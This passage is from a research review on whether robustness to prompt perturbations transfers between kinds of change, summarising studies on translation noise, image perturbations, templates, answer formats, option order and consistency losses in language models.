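Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, challenged the claim that artificial noise can't prepare a network for human errors. They used a letter-based design similar to Belinkov and Bisk's, but added deleted and inserted letters. When the German test text contained as many human errors as their collection allowed, a model trained on clean text scored 12.5. Training on a mix of deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps raised the score to 23.3, recovering half of the points lost to the errors.

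The breakdown by kind of noise partly supports the separate view despite this result. Deletions alone raised the score by 4.9 points, insertions by 2.5 and swaps by 1.6, while substitutions lowered it by 0.5. Belinkov and Bisk checked about 40 German errors by hand and found that 32 percent were missing letters, so deletion noise resembles a common human error. Removing deletions from the mix cut the score to 15.0, so the other three kinds together were less useful than deletions alone, which best matched the test and scored 17.4.

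Resemblance doesn't explain everything, however. Training on substitutions alone didn't help, but including them in the full mix added about three points. Part of this difference may be due to quantity, because the full mix altered 40 percent of words and each single kind only 10 percent. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions change the distances between letters, which forces the network to tolerate letters in unexpected places. If so, the network learned to handle more than missing letters, though still only misspellings. On Reddit posts, which differ from standard text more in slang and style than in spelling, the same training raised scores by only half a point in one translation direction and lowered them by the same amount in the other.

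These studies clearly show that models can learn robustness to each kind of perturbation separately, but they are weaker evidence about large language models. The argument for general transfer assumes that the training strengthens a grasp of meaning the model already has from pretraining, and the translation networks learned from scratch. With CoIN, which started from a pretrained model, training on paraphrases did help with misspellings.

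### Image classifiers

Research on images offers evidence in both directions. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) is a companion to the study that normalized accuracy by direct training. It used adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches for a small alteration that fools the current network, and the network then trains on the altered image. The study compared five types of alteration at several strengths each, for 32 attacks in all. Three types changed pixel values under different limits, one changed the image's JPEG encoding, and one warped the image as if it were printed on rubber.

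Training against strong warping (strengths of 4 and above on a scale from 0.25 to 16) generally raised accuracy on strongly warped images and lowered it against every other type of attack. Because the scale was so wide, the researchers could rule out having simply compared a weak attack with a strong one.

Protection transferred better between some pairs of attacks. One common attack limits how much any single pixel can change, and another limits the total change to the image, measured as a Euclidean distance. Training against the second protected nearly as well against the first as direct training did, and better against all the other types. As with the scrambled words, one kind of training covered much of what another does.

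Studies of more ordinary image changes found much broader transfer. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) trained classifiers on one of six changes at a time: warping, a large dot covering part of the image, random pixel noise, a wave-like distortion, altered color saturation and blur. They set the strength of each change so that it lowered accuracy by 10 points in a classifier not trained on it. Training on warping, dots or waves improved accuracy on most of the other changes. It also helped against adversarial attacks, and on two of the five datasets it recovered all the accuracy lost to the attacks. Training on random pixel noise transferred least, and on one dataset it increased the accuracy lost to other changes.

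*Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2021) extended this to six datasets with similar results. Most of the exceptions were pairs like warping and pixel noise, where training on warping did not help with pixel noise on three datasets. By contrast, adversarial training left classifiers more vulnerable to natural changes on datasets with many similar categories, such as 200 species of birds, and in some cases nearly doubled the loss.

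Warping transferred poorly in one set of experiments and well in the other, so the type of change alone doesn't determine whether robustness transfers. One likely reason for the difference is strength, since a change that lowers scores by 10 points is mild, and mild tests tend to overstate transfer. Another likely reason is that the natural changes were random, while an adversarial attack searches for the network's weak spots. A network can block such an attack by fixing only those weak spots.

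Some of the apparent transfer may also come from the classifier getting better at the task overall. After training on natural changes, accuracy on clean images rose from 93.2 to as much as 95.0 percent on one dataset and from 88.6 to as much as 91.8 percent on another. A classifier that is two or three points better on clean images will probably also do better on any kind of altered image. Gulshad and Smeulders checked that extra training on clean images didn't raise clean accuracy by the same amount, but they didn't report how that extra training affected accuracy on unfamiliar changes.

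Even so, these results count against a strong version of the view that each kind of perturbation is learned separately. A user's typos and rewordings are more like natural changes than attacks, because the user didn't choose them to fool the model. Gulshad and colleagues argue that two ordinary photographs of the same object may differ by something like a warp or an obstruction, so training on these changes teaches the network more about the object. Paraphrases might do the same for a language model, because people do ask the same question in different words, but random strings and swapped letters seem less likely to.

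### Every kind of edit against every other

One way to test the separate view on language models is to train on each kind of perturbation alone and test on all of them. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, using RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model that classifies text but doesn't write it. The task was to read a table of facts and decide whether a sentence about it was true, false or impossible to judge from the table. They first trained the model on the ordinary task, then trained a separate copy on each kind of edit to the sentence, using 500 further examples per copy. They tested each copy on 1,000 examples of every kind of edit.

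| Further training | Original test | Typos | Paraphrases | Negation | Numbers | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 57.3 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 |
| Typos | 75.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| Paraphrases | 73.6 | 58.3 | 66.8 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Negation | 66.9 | 52.8 | 62.4 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Numbers | 62.1 | 47.3 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 |
| Locations | 55.8 | 47.4 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 |

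Training on number edits improved accuracy on location edits almost as much as direct training did, and the reverse was also true. Number training raised accuracy on locations from 70.2 to 83.0, compared with 86.1 for direct training. The transfer ratio, which divides the first gain by the second, was 12.8/15.9, or about 0.81. In the other direction it was 17.4/18.2, or about 0.96. Both kinds of training lowered accuracy on typos by 10 points. On paraphrases, number training lowered accuracy by 9.5 points and location training by 13.6.

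Edits to numbers, locations and negation can change the right answer. In the paper's example, a table gives 2018 as the year a comic began its run, and the edit changes a true claim that it has run for over 5 years into a false claim that it has run for over 10. A model that gave the same answer to both would get one of them wrong. These edits therefore test whether a model notices a change in meaning, which is a different skill from prompt invariance, so the results don't establish that perturbations form two clusters that transfer within each cluster and interfere between them.

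The high ratios are still informative about generalization. Checking a number against a table is plausibly the same skill as checking a place name, so one fix would work for both. Negation needs a different skill, and training on it barely affected performance on numbers and didn't help with locations.

The losses on typos and paraphrases probably have little to do with robustness, because the model became worse at the task as a whole. Training on locations lowered accuracy on the original test by 17 points, more than it lowered accuracy on typos or paraphrases. One possible reason is that most edits to numbers and places turn true statements into false ones, so a model can score well on both by answering "false" more often.

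Another result in the paper fits this explanation. When Gupta and colleagues trained on 500 typo examples and 500 number examples together, accuracy on the original test fell by only 2 points, compared with 11 after training on numbers alone. The gain on locations also shrank, from 12.8 points to 7.5. Typos don't change the right answer, so adding them may have corrected a bias toward "false" that had caused part of the earlier gain.

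Accuracy on the two kinds of edit that do test invariance barely changed after training on them. Training on typos raised accuracy on typos by 1.9 points, less than the 2.6-point rise on the original test. Training on paraphrases lowered accuracy on paraphrases by 0.3 points. Sampling error on 1,000 examples is about 1.5 points, so neither result differs clearly from zero. This makes a transfer ratio meaningless. From typos to paraphrases, for instance, it would be 1.2 divided by −0.3, or −4. Perhaps 500 examples were too few, since the translation networks needed whole training sets of noisy text. Because direct training had no clear effect, the experiment can't show whether training on one kind of edit transfers to another.

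Gupta and colleagues also tested whether training on all five kinds of edit together helped the model handle one it hadn't been trained on, in which two words trade places ("was inside born of the US"). Accuracy fell from 79 percent before this training to between 71.6 and 74.6 percent after it, depending on the number of examples. The researchers still present this as an improvement, because accuracy mostly rose within that range as they added examples. The drop could be due to chance, since the test had only about 100 sentences, but the result doesn't support the idea that training on several kinds of edit made the model robust in general.

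They found what looked like broader transfer when they used a prompt to teach GPT-3.5 about edits instead of training it. A prompt that described typos and gave worked examples raised accuracy on the other four kinds of edit by an average of 7.7 points over a prompt with no worked examples. The researchers conclude that warning a model about one kind of edit prepares it for others. However, a better control is their prompt with the same number of ordinary examples and no mention of edits. Compared with that control, the typo prompt gained only 2.5 points on the other kinds of edit, and prompts about each of the remaining four kinds lost between 1 and 2.5.

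The matrix is therefore less conclusive than it seems. BCT did not make GPT-3.5 more consistent when prompts were reworded, which is clearer evidence of separate learning in large language models.

### Option order as a special case

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) describes set-based prompting, which makes a model perfectly invariant to the order of answer options without any training. The method removes the information about order before the model can use it.

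A language model combines information from different tokens through attention. In simplified form, the output of one attention step for token i is

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · aᵢⱼ · W(xⱼ + pᵢⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the content of token j, pᵢⱼ encodes its position, aᵢⱼ is its weight for token i, and W is a matrix learned in training. The mask Mᵢⱼ is 1 if token i can use token j and 0 otherwise. Normally a token can use itself and every token before it. A sum is the same in any order, so token order can affect the result only through the positions and the mask.

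Set-based prompting changes both the positions of the options' tokens and which other tokens they can use. Suppose a question fills positions 1 to 12 and has two options, one of eight tokens and one of six. In an ordinary prompt, the first option fills positions 13 to 20 and the second fills 21 to 26, and tokens in the second can use information from the first. With set-based prompting, both options start at position 13, neither can use information from the other, and the text after them starts at position 21. Swapping the options doesn't change any token's position or which tokens it can use. The sums at every layer contain the same terms as before the swap, so the model must give the same output. McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove this for any number of options.

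The guarantee requires options without letters or numbers. If the prompt labels two options A and B, swapping their contents changes the text, and the labels reintroduce information about order. The researchers therefore put each option in quotation marks and had the model pick the one to which it assigned the highest probability.

Invariance modestly reduced accuracy. On a test of everyday knowledge, all but one of the models scored within the range of their results on two ordinary orderings. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, Llama 2 models did about as well as they did with a typical ordering, while Llama 3 models did as badly as they did with their worst one. The researchers suggest several reasons for the drop, including that the model can no longer interpret each option in light of the others and that it never saw text in this format during training.

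Fine-tuning can address the unfamiliar format. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained two versions of Llama-2-7B on about 12,000 MMLU questions in set format, with a control run on the same questions in the ordinary format. Standard cross-entropy loss made accuracy worse. They had more success with a loss that compares the right option to the strongest wrong one:

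loss = max(0, m − (p − n))

where p is the average log-probability per token of the right option, n is the highest such value among the wrong options, and m is a margin, set to 1. If p is −1.2 and n is −1.5, the loss is 0.7, and it reaches zero only when the right option leads by at least 1. Cross-entropy raises the probability of the right answer but doesn't directly penalize a wrong answer that comes almost as close.

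After this training, both models did better in set format than before on two other multiple-choice tests, and better than the control models. On the test of everyday knowledge, they answered a larger share of questions correctly than the original models had in at least one of two orderings. So the skill transferred to new questions, but not to a new kind of task. When Brown and McIlroy split financial reports into parts and asked a model to summarize them in set format, the summaries were clearly worse than in the ordinary format, and fine-tuning didn't help.

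The format already guaranteed that these models would ignore order, so the fine-tuning only taught them to answer well despite the format. *Set-LLM* (2025) builds the changes to positions and mask into the model's architecture, and also proves that order can't affect the output.

Such a proof covers only option order, because it relies on reordering leaving every term in the sum unchanged. A typo replaces some of the tokens, so the contents xⱼ change. A paraphrase may also change the number of tokens, and a new template changes the text around the options. The proof doesn't limit how far any of these changes can shift the answer. Like the translation network that averaged letters, a model with set-based prompting can be fully invariant to one kind of perturbation while remaining just as fragile to the others.

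Training for order independence might still affect robustness to other kinds of prompt change, since fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. There appears to be no published test of whether it makes a model more robust to rewording, typos or new templates. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested only reordering, as did Brown and McIlroy. In at least one test of whether training on other changes helps with reordering, BCT did no better than its control run when two texts swapped places.

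## The case that transfer comes from variety in the training data

A model trained on one kind of perturbation needs only one narrow fix, but a model trained on twenty kinds may need twenty. A general habit of answering based on the prompt's meaning is presumably harder to learn than any single fix, but the model has to learn it only once. Suppose the fixes are all equally hard to learn and the general habit is eight times as hard as one fix. Training on three kinds of perturbation then favors three separate fixes, while training on twenty favors the general habit.

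These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. But the argument implies, as the other two views don't, that robustness to an untrained family should be slight after narrow training and grow as the mix widens. BCT provides some support, since it transferred about three times as well when the trained cue came in many phrasings. On the other hand, Belinkov and Bisk's translation network improved very little on human errors after training on two kinds of artificial noise together.

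A wide mix can also make a model look general when it isn't. The more kinds of change a trainer includes, the more likely a test is to resemble one of them. A model that had learned to ignore twenty kinds of change separately would pass most robustness tests, because the people who write tests and the people who build training sets tend to think of the same perturbations. This wider coverage is useful, but it fails when a user makes a change nobody anticipated. The proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues supports only this kind of coverage, since it guarantees removal only of style factors that vary in the training pairs.

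To separate the two, a researcher could leave one family of prompt changes, such as reordered options, out of training and vary the number of other families included, keeping the total number of examples fixed. If robustness to reordering rises steadily as the mix grows from one other family to three to ten, variety is producing the transfer. If it stays flat until the mix includes something similar, such as shuffled lists, the gain comes from coverage. Several of the studies below include part of this experiment, but none includes all of it.

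### More templates

Flip-Flop Consistency, the method that Hejabi and colleagues tested on held-out templates, does not require correct answers for training. If a dataset has ten templates and the model answers a question "yes" under seven of them and "no" under three, the method uses "yes" as the training target under all ten. If no answer appears under more than half the templates, the method skips the question.

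An alignment loss then compares the templates with each other. For each template that voted with the majority, the method measures how far the majority answer leads its closest rival in log-probability. The most confident few become a reference group, and training pulls the other templates toward that group's average:

loss = λ · CE + β · JS + w · average of KL(q_s ‖ q̄)

CE is the cross-entropy loss for the majority answer under every template. JS measures how much the output distributions in the reference group differ from one another. In the last term, q_s is the distribution under a template outside the group, q̄ is the group's average, and KL measures how far q_s is from q̄. The weight w grows as the outside templates give the majority answer less probability relative to the group. The reference group is meant to avoid a problem with an older method, which pulled every template toward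 the average of all templates, including the bad ones.

With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Flip-Flop Consistency raised agreement by 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9 on average over 11 datasets. The majority vote alone gave gains of 11.7 and 8.4, so the alignment loss added little. The quality of the vote also depends on the model's initial answers. The majority labels had an F1 of 83 on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, but an F1 of 1 on WiC.

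The researchers ran the held-out test on RTE and the three rounds of ANLI, a harder collection of the same kind of question. Each ANLI round has 15 templates. They kept the last five for testing and trained on the first five, then on the first ten. RTE has ten templates, so they trained on five and tested on the other five. They conclude that training on more templates improves accuracy and agreement on the held-out ones.

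Part of that conclusion rests on tests that weren't held out. Some models were trained on all 15 ANLI templates or on more than five of the ten RTE templates, so their training sets must include templates from the test. Only the step from five to ten ANLI templates is a fair comparison. With that step, performance improved on the first two rounds and fell slightly on the third, where it recovered only when the test templates were added to the training set.

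Another of their experiments is a rough test of the variety view. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the ten others, and agreement rose in 64 of 80 pairings. If the number of templates drove this transfer, the models trained on ANLI should have done best. Their agreement on other datasets rose by an average of 7.5 points, against 8.1 for models trained on one of three datasets with only four or five templates each. The model trained on RTE, which has ten templates, gained the least, at 5.9. This is only weak evidence against the variety view, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

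All these tests stay within the family of templates. Hejabi and colleagues state that they didn't test changes to characters, words or sentences.

Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, used far more variety. They had ten language models write prompts for each task, then split the prompts at random into 400 for training and 50 for testing. While fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, they switched to a new random prompt every few steps. They compared this with fine-tuning on a single prompt, chosen in four ways.

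On the unseen prompts, the model trained on varied prompts averaged 87.5 percent accuracy over five test sets, with a standard deviation across prompts of 1.3 points. The best single-prompt model averaged 83.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The 87.5 percent figure comes from using the same training settings for every dataset. The paper's headline figures are slightly better because they mix settings. Both models were fine-tuned on the same task, so this is good evidence that variety helps with new prompts of the same kind.

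A random split makes the test prompts about as similar to the training prompts as the training prompts are to each other. Wei and colleagues found that about ten prompts were usually enough, with only small gains beyond that. We would expect this if ten prompts already represent the pool fairly well. A general habit might have kept developing with 50 or 400 prompts, but a test drawn from the same pool could have shown little of that improvement.

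In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) had less success with formatting. They built formats from six components, such as the capitalization of labels, the separators between parts of the prompt, and whether options have letters or numbers. They fine-tuned eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on examples in varied formats, using LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. For each of 52 tasks, they measured the spread, the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

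Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy a lot but barely affected the spread, even though the training and test formats came from the same set. Compared with a model without fine-tuning that saw two worked examples in its prompt, the fine-tuned model's spread was clearly smaller in one of eight cases, clearly larger in another, and not clearly different in the other six.

The conflict with PAFT may come from the choice of baseline. Wei and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on varied prompts with models fine-tuned on a single prompt. Seleznyov and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models given worked examples in the right format, which probably removes some sensitivity by itself. The way researchers read the model's answer also matters. For Gemma 2 9B, two standard deviations across formats were 3 points when researchers picked the option with the highest probability, and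 32 points when the model wrote out its answer. Most methods that Seleznyov and colleagues compared need those probabilities, so they probably used the first procedure, which left little for training to improve.

The study also tested the models under two less familiar conditions. In one, the test formats were new combinations of components the models had seen separately. The results hardly changed, and the researchers suspect this is because the training hadn't made the models more robust. In the other, they fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset and tested them on the 52 tasks. Accuracy fell below that of the untrained models with worked examples. Neither test left out a whole family, and neither gives reason to expect that varied formatting would help with typos or paraphrases.

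### The same question in four answer formats

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, made a much larger change to the prompt by rewriting 11,842 exam questions in four answer formats: multiple choice, true/false, fill in the blank and open-ended. Each question had three paraphrases per format, and a model counted as solving the question in that format if it answered at least two correctly.

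These format changes differ somewhat from the usual perturbations because they also affect difficulty. Recognizing the right answer in a list is easier than recalling it, so some of the difference in scores between formats reflects what a model knows. The researchers therefore also report the share of questions that the model solved in all four formats. The table gives the results for GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, as percentages of test questions.

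| Fine-tuning | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Open-ended | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| 30% of questions in all formats | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 |
| All questions in all formats | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 19.6 |

Extra multiple-choice training improved multiple-choice accuracy but hardly helped with other formats, even though the training data had plenty of variety in wording and option order. Each question came in three paraphrases, and the order of the options could change. True/false accuracy rose by 1 point, open-ended accuracy stayed the same, and fill-in-the-blank accuracy fell by 2 points. Training on all four formats raised these by 15, 8 and 8 points, respectively. If we use those gains as a stand-in for direct training on each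 format, the transfer ratios from multiple choice are about 0.07, zero and −0.3.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. The multiple-choice run used as many examples as the run in the third row, in which a random 30 percent of the questions appeared in all formats and the rest only as multiple choice. (The run in the last row used about twice as many.) When the researchers put only 10 percent of the questions in all formats, the share solved in all four still rose to 16.2 percent, an increase more than half as large as the full gain. So the model didn't need to see every question in every format, and what it learned about formats worked on new questions.

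Part of the rise in the last column comes from the model solving more fill-in questions, which are the bottleneck. Its answers also became more consistent across formats. Of the questions it could solve as fill-ins, it solved 49 percent in all three other formats before training, 53 percent after training on multiple choice alone, and 60 percent after training on all formats.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues conclude that format diversity is the key driver of robustness. Their results support this if robustness means doing well on the formats in the training set. But every run that improved performance on all four formats had trained on all four. No run trained on three formats and tested on the fourth, so the experiment can't show whether robustness transfers to a new one. Holding out open-ended questions would be especially informative, because users ask those most often.

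The benefit also shrank on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of difficult reasoning problems in three of the formats. Training on all formats improved accuracy by 0.9 points on multiple choice, 0.1 on true/false and 1.2 on open-ended problems. Multiple-choice training improved accuracy by 1.7 points on multiple choice and 0.5 on true/false, but reduced it by 1.1 on open-ended problems.

Model size mattered more than any of this training. Liu, Zheng and colleagues divide the share of questions solved in all four formats by the share solved in at least one, which partly adjusts for differences in knowledge between models. This ratio was 0.16 for GLM4-9B and rose to 0.21 after training on all formats. The 32-billion-parameter version started at 0.29 and rose to 0.33. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a ratio of 0.21 without this training, while an 8-billion-parameter one reached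 only 0.15 after training on all formats. Larger models may have learned more from the variety in their pretraining data, or they may have stronger knowledge of the answers.

### Single and mixed perturbations in code models

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, come closer to the right experiment because they trained on types of perturbation separately as well as together. They altered programming task descriptions in nine ways. Three changed characters (typos, swapped letters and changed case), three changed words (such as inserting synonyms), and three changed whole sentences (translating them into another language and back, or changing the tense). They fine-tuned six models on each type and on all types together, with a control run on clean descriptions.

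For most models, they tested each type of training only on the matching type of perturbation. They report results on other types only for the smallest model, StarCoderBase-1B. The table gives the percentage of programming problems it solved.

| Test | No fine-tuning | Clean | Characters | Words | Sentences | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.3 | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
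| Characters | 2.3 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Words | 2.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| Sentences | 3.4 | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

Fine-tuning on clean descriptions raised the score on word changes from 2.9 to 18.4, more than training on either character changes or word changes did. Training on character changes raised it to 15.2, a gain about 90 percent as large as the one from training on word changes directly. Without the clean run as a control, that would look like strong transfer. In the six cases where the training and test types differ, training on perturbed descriptions did 1.2 points worse on average than training on clean ones.

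The mixed training beat clean training by 2.3 points on character changes and by 0.1 and 0.3 points on the other two types. The researchers describe it as having superior generalization across types, but the mix contained every type in the test, so this again shows the effect of training on the tested types. The differences are also small for a test of 161 problems, where a score near 18 percent has a sampling error of about 3 points.

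Liu, Foundjem and colleagues draw a more favorable conclusion because they mainly measure robustness by relative degradation, the share of its score on clean prompts that a model loses when the prompt changes. A model can improve on this measure by getting worse at clean prompts. For example, training on word changes cut relative degradation on word changes from 14 percent to 4 percent, but the model solved fewer of the altered problems than the control did. The same happened in some finer comparisons among character changes. The researchers single out training on changed letter case for generalizing well to typos and swapped letters, with scores of 17.3 and 18.1, but the control scored slightly higher, at 17.5 and 18.7.

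Results for the other models were similar. Averaged over all six, the score on a test that mixed every type was 6.2 percent before fine-tuning, 26.3 after clean fine-tuning and 26.8 after perturbed fine-tuning. But one version of CodeLlama scored 3.9 points above its control, and DeepSeek-Coder scored 2.8 points below its own.

### Models with the broadest training

The largest commercial models have probably trained on more kinds of variation than any experiment could include. Their pretraining text contains misspellings, slang and every common layout, and developers then train them further on a wide range of tasks. If training on enough variety teaches a model to ignore irrelevant changes in general, these models should already do so.

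Large models are more robust to formatting than small models. Seleznyov and colleagues found that, on ten of their tasks, the spread between the best and worst formats averaged 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On some single tasks, the two large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points.

Testing several families of prompt changes is more informative, because a general habit should reduce sensitivity to all of them. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied four groups of perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes included typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding put spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Added context included personas and emotional phrases. The fourth group was paraphrases written by GPT-4o. For each group, the table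 gives the accuracy drop in points under the most damaging perturbation, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

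The commercial models' robustness varies widely by type of prompt change. Padding reduced Claude Opus 4.5's performance less than a tenth as much as the small Llama model's, but word-level changes reduced it about two thirds as much. Padding had almost no effect on GPT-5, but word-level changes hurt it as much as they hurt the small Llama model, and it was also the most sensitive to paraphrases. These results look more like separate strengths than a single general ability that improves with variety in the training data.

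Some of the unevenness may have other causes. Word-level changes may do more damage because they break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, though a check by a language model and human annotators found that 99.8 percent of the altered prompts kept all the crucial information. GPT-4o's paraphrases may be unusually easy to read, which would make most models look more robust in the last column than they are. Reporting the worst perturbation in each group also exaggerates the drops a little, because one of several noisy scores will be low by chance. The models also differ in size, design and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

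Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt and how much from the questions. If p is the share of a question's variants that the model gets right, and p̄ is the average of p over all questions, then

prompt share = average of p(1 − p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

A model that gets the same questions right under every variant has a share of zero. A model that gets half the questions right under every variant, and each of the others right under half the variants, has a share of 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds. The share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because the researchers ran each prompt only once, so they include some random variation between runs.

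Reasoning helped accuracy more than robustness. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three of the most damaging word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Perturbations can also compound. Some pairs of changes lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's MMLU accuracy by up to 45 percent, far more than either change alone, and their order affected the result.

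The commercial models in this test are no longer the newest, and stronger ones may be less sensitive. But even if a model ignored all four groups of perturbations, that wouldn't settle the question, because we don't know which perturbations its developers trained it on. GPT-5 may ignore padding because broad training taught it to ignore irrelevant changes in general, or because its training data contained many prompts with stray quotation marks and line breaks.

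More recent evidence comes from a family of prompt changes that add misleading content. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems, with and without a red herring. The red herring lowered average accuracy from 55 to 44 percent when the models gave no explanation. The models ranged widely in ability, so the average doesn't show how much the strongest ones lost. The researchers also asked each question in five rounds and scored how rarely the answer changed. This score was almost the same with the red herring as without it (0.867 and 0.860), so asking the same question again would not have revealed the loss of accuracy.

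## Whether consistency losses carry over better than varied training data

Suppose two developers fine-tune the same model on the same questions in the same set of templates. One uses ordinary fine-tuning, and the other adds a loss that grows when the model responds differently to two versions of a question. If models learn consistency as a general habit, the second model should do better on prompts that neither developer used, because the added loss rewards consistency directly. If transfer comes from variety in the data, the loss should add little, since both models were trained on the same data. If models learn to ignore each kind of change separately, the loss may help on the trained templates but should not help on other prompts.

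Sadrieh and Štefánik made this comparison with four models: Qwen3 with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion. They chose versions without instruction tuning, so that any robustness would come from the experiment. They updated all the weights of the small models and used LoRA for the large ones. The 11 test datasets differ from the 48 training datasets in both tasks and templates.

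They tried ordinary fine-tuning with four ways of filling a batch, the group of examples the model processes together. The first used a single template per dataset. The other three used many templates. One of these shuffled them at random, another used only one template in each batch, and the last put every version of a question in the same batch.

They compared these with two added losses. One was the contrastive loss from CoIN, which had narrowed the accuracy gap on misspelled instructions in the original study. The other was prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), by Qiang and colleagues, which penalizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's output distributions p and q for two versions of a prompt:

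JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

KL(p ‖ m) is the average of log(p/m), weighted by p, and is zero when p equals m. In the earlier example, the model favors the tall person at 95 percent in one wording and 55 percent in another, so the midpoint m is 75 percent and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Unlike KL, this divergence is the same in both directions, so neither template is treated as the standard for the other. For paraphrases, PPCL averages the model's distributions over all the tokens of an answer before comparing them.

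The table gives each model's average Rouge-L score over all test templates, followed by its Rouge-L score on the worst template of each dataset.

| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template per dataset | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
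| One template per batch | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| All versions in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

No method came close to removing the sensitivity to templates. Averaged over the models, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 57 percent of the average score after training on a single template, and 40 to 47 percent with the methods that used several templates.

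On both small models, using one template per batch matched or beat PPCL and CoIN, both on average and on the worst template. The results for the large models are less clear. On the large Qwen model, PPCL and CoIN both beat using one template per batch, and CoIN had the highest average. On the large Llama model, the averages hardly differed. Of the methods that used several templates, only CoIN beat training on a single template when measured on the worst template.

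PPCL also did best on the large Llama model under a second measure, which counts the option assigned the highest probability as the model's answer. Its average accuracy was 58.7 percent, against 56.4 for shuffled templates, and its worst-template accuracy was 48.7 percent, against 45.6. On the large Qwen model, all the methods' average accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other.

Sadrieh's thesis covers largely the same experiments, but some of its rankings differ from the paper's. In the thesis, PPCL scored 0.563 on the large Llama model's worst templates, the best of any method, compared with 0.470 in the paper. Shuffled templates beat one template per batch on three of the four models in the thesis, whereas the paper favors one template per batch on the small models. The thesis tested three fewer templates and used a different set of templates for training, so the shift has several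 possible causes. The significance tests in both works resample test questions but don't account for random variation between training runs, so a difference of a few points between two methods is weak evidence.

PPCL can be compared more closely with the thesis's run that put all versions in one batch, which used the same templates and batches but not the consistency loss. Adding the loss raised the average from 0.504 to 0.521 on the small Llama model and from 0.640 to 0.655 on the large one, but lowered it from 0.547 to 0.511 on the small Qwen model. The learning rate also changed in all three cases. It stayed the same only for the large Qwen model, where adding the loss raised the average from 0.561 to 0.569 and the worst-template score from 0.394 to 0.396.

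### What the losses changed inside the models

A loss could fail to improve robustness because training never reduced it, or because reducing it didn't help. After training, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the quantities that each loss targets to distinguish between these explanations.

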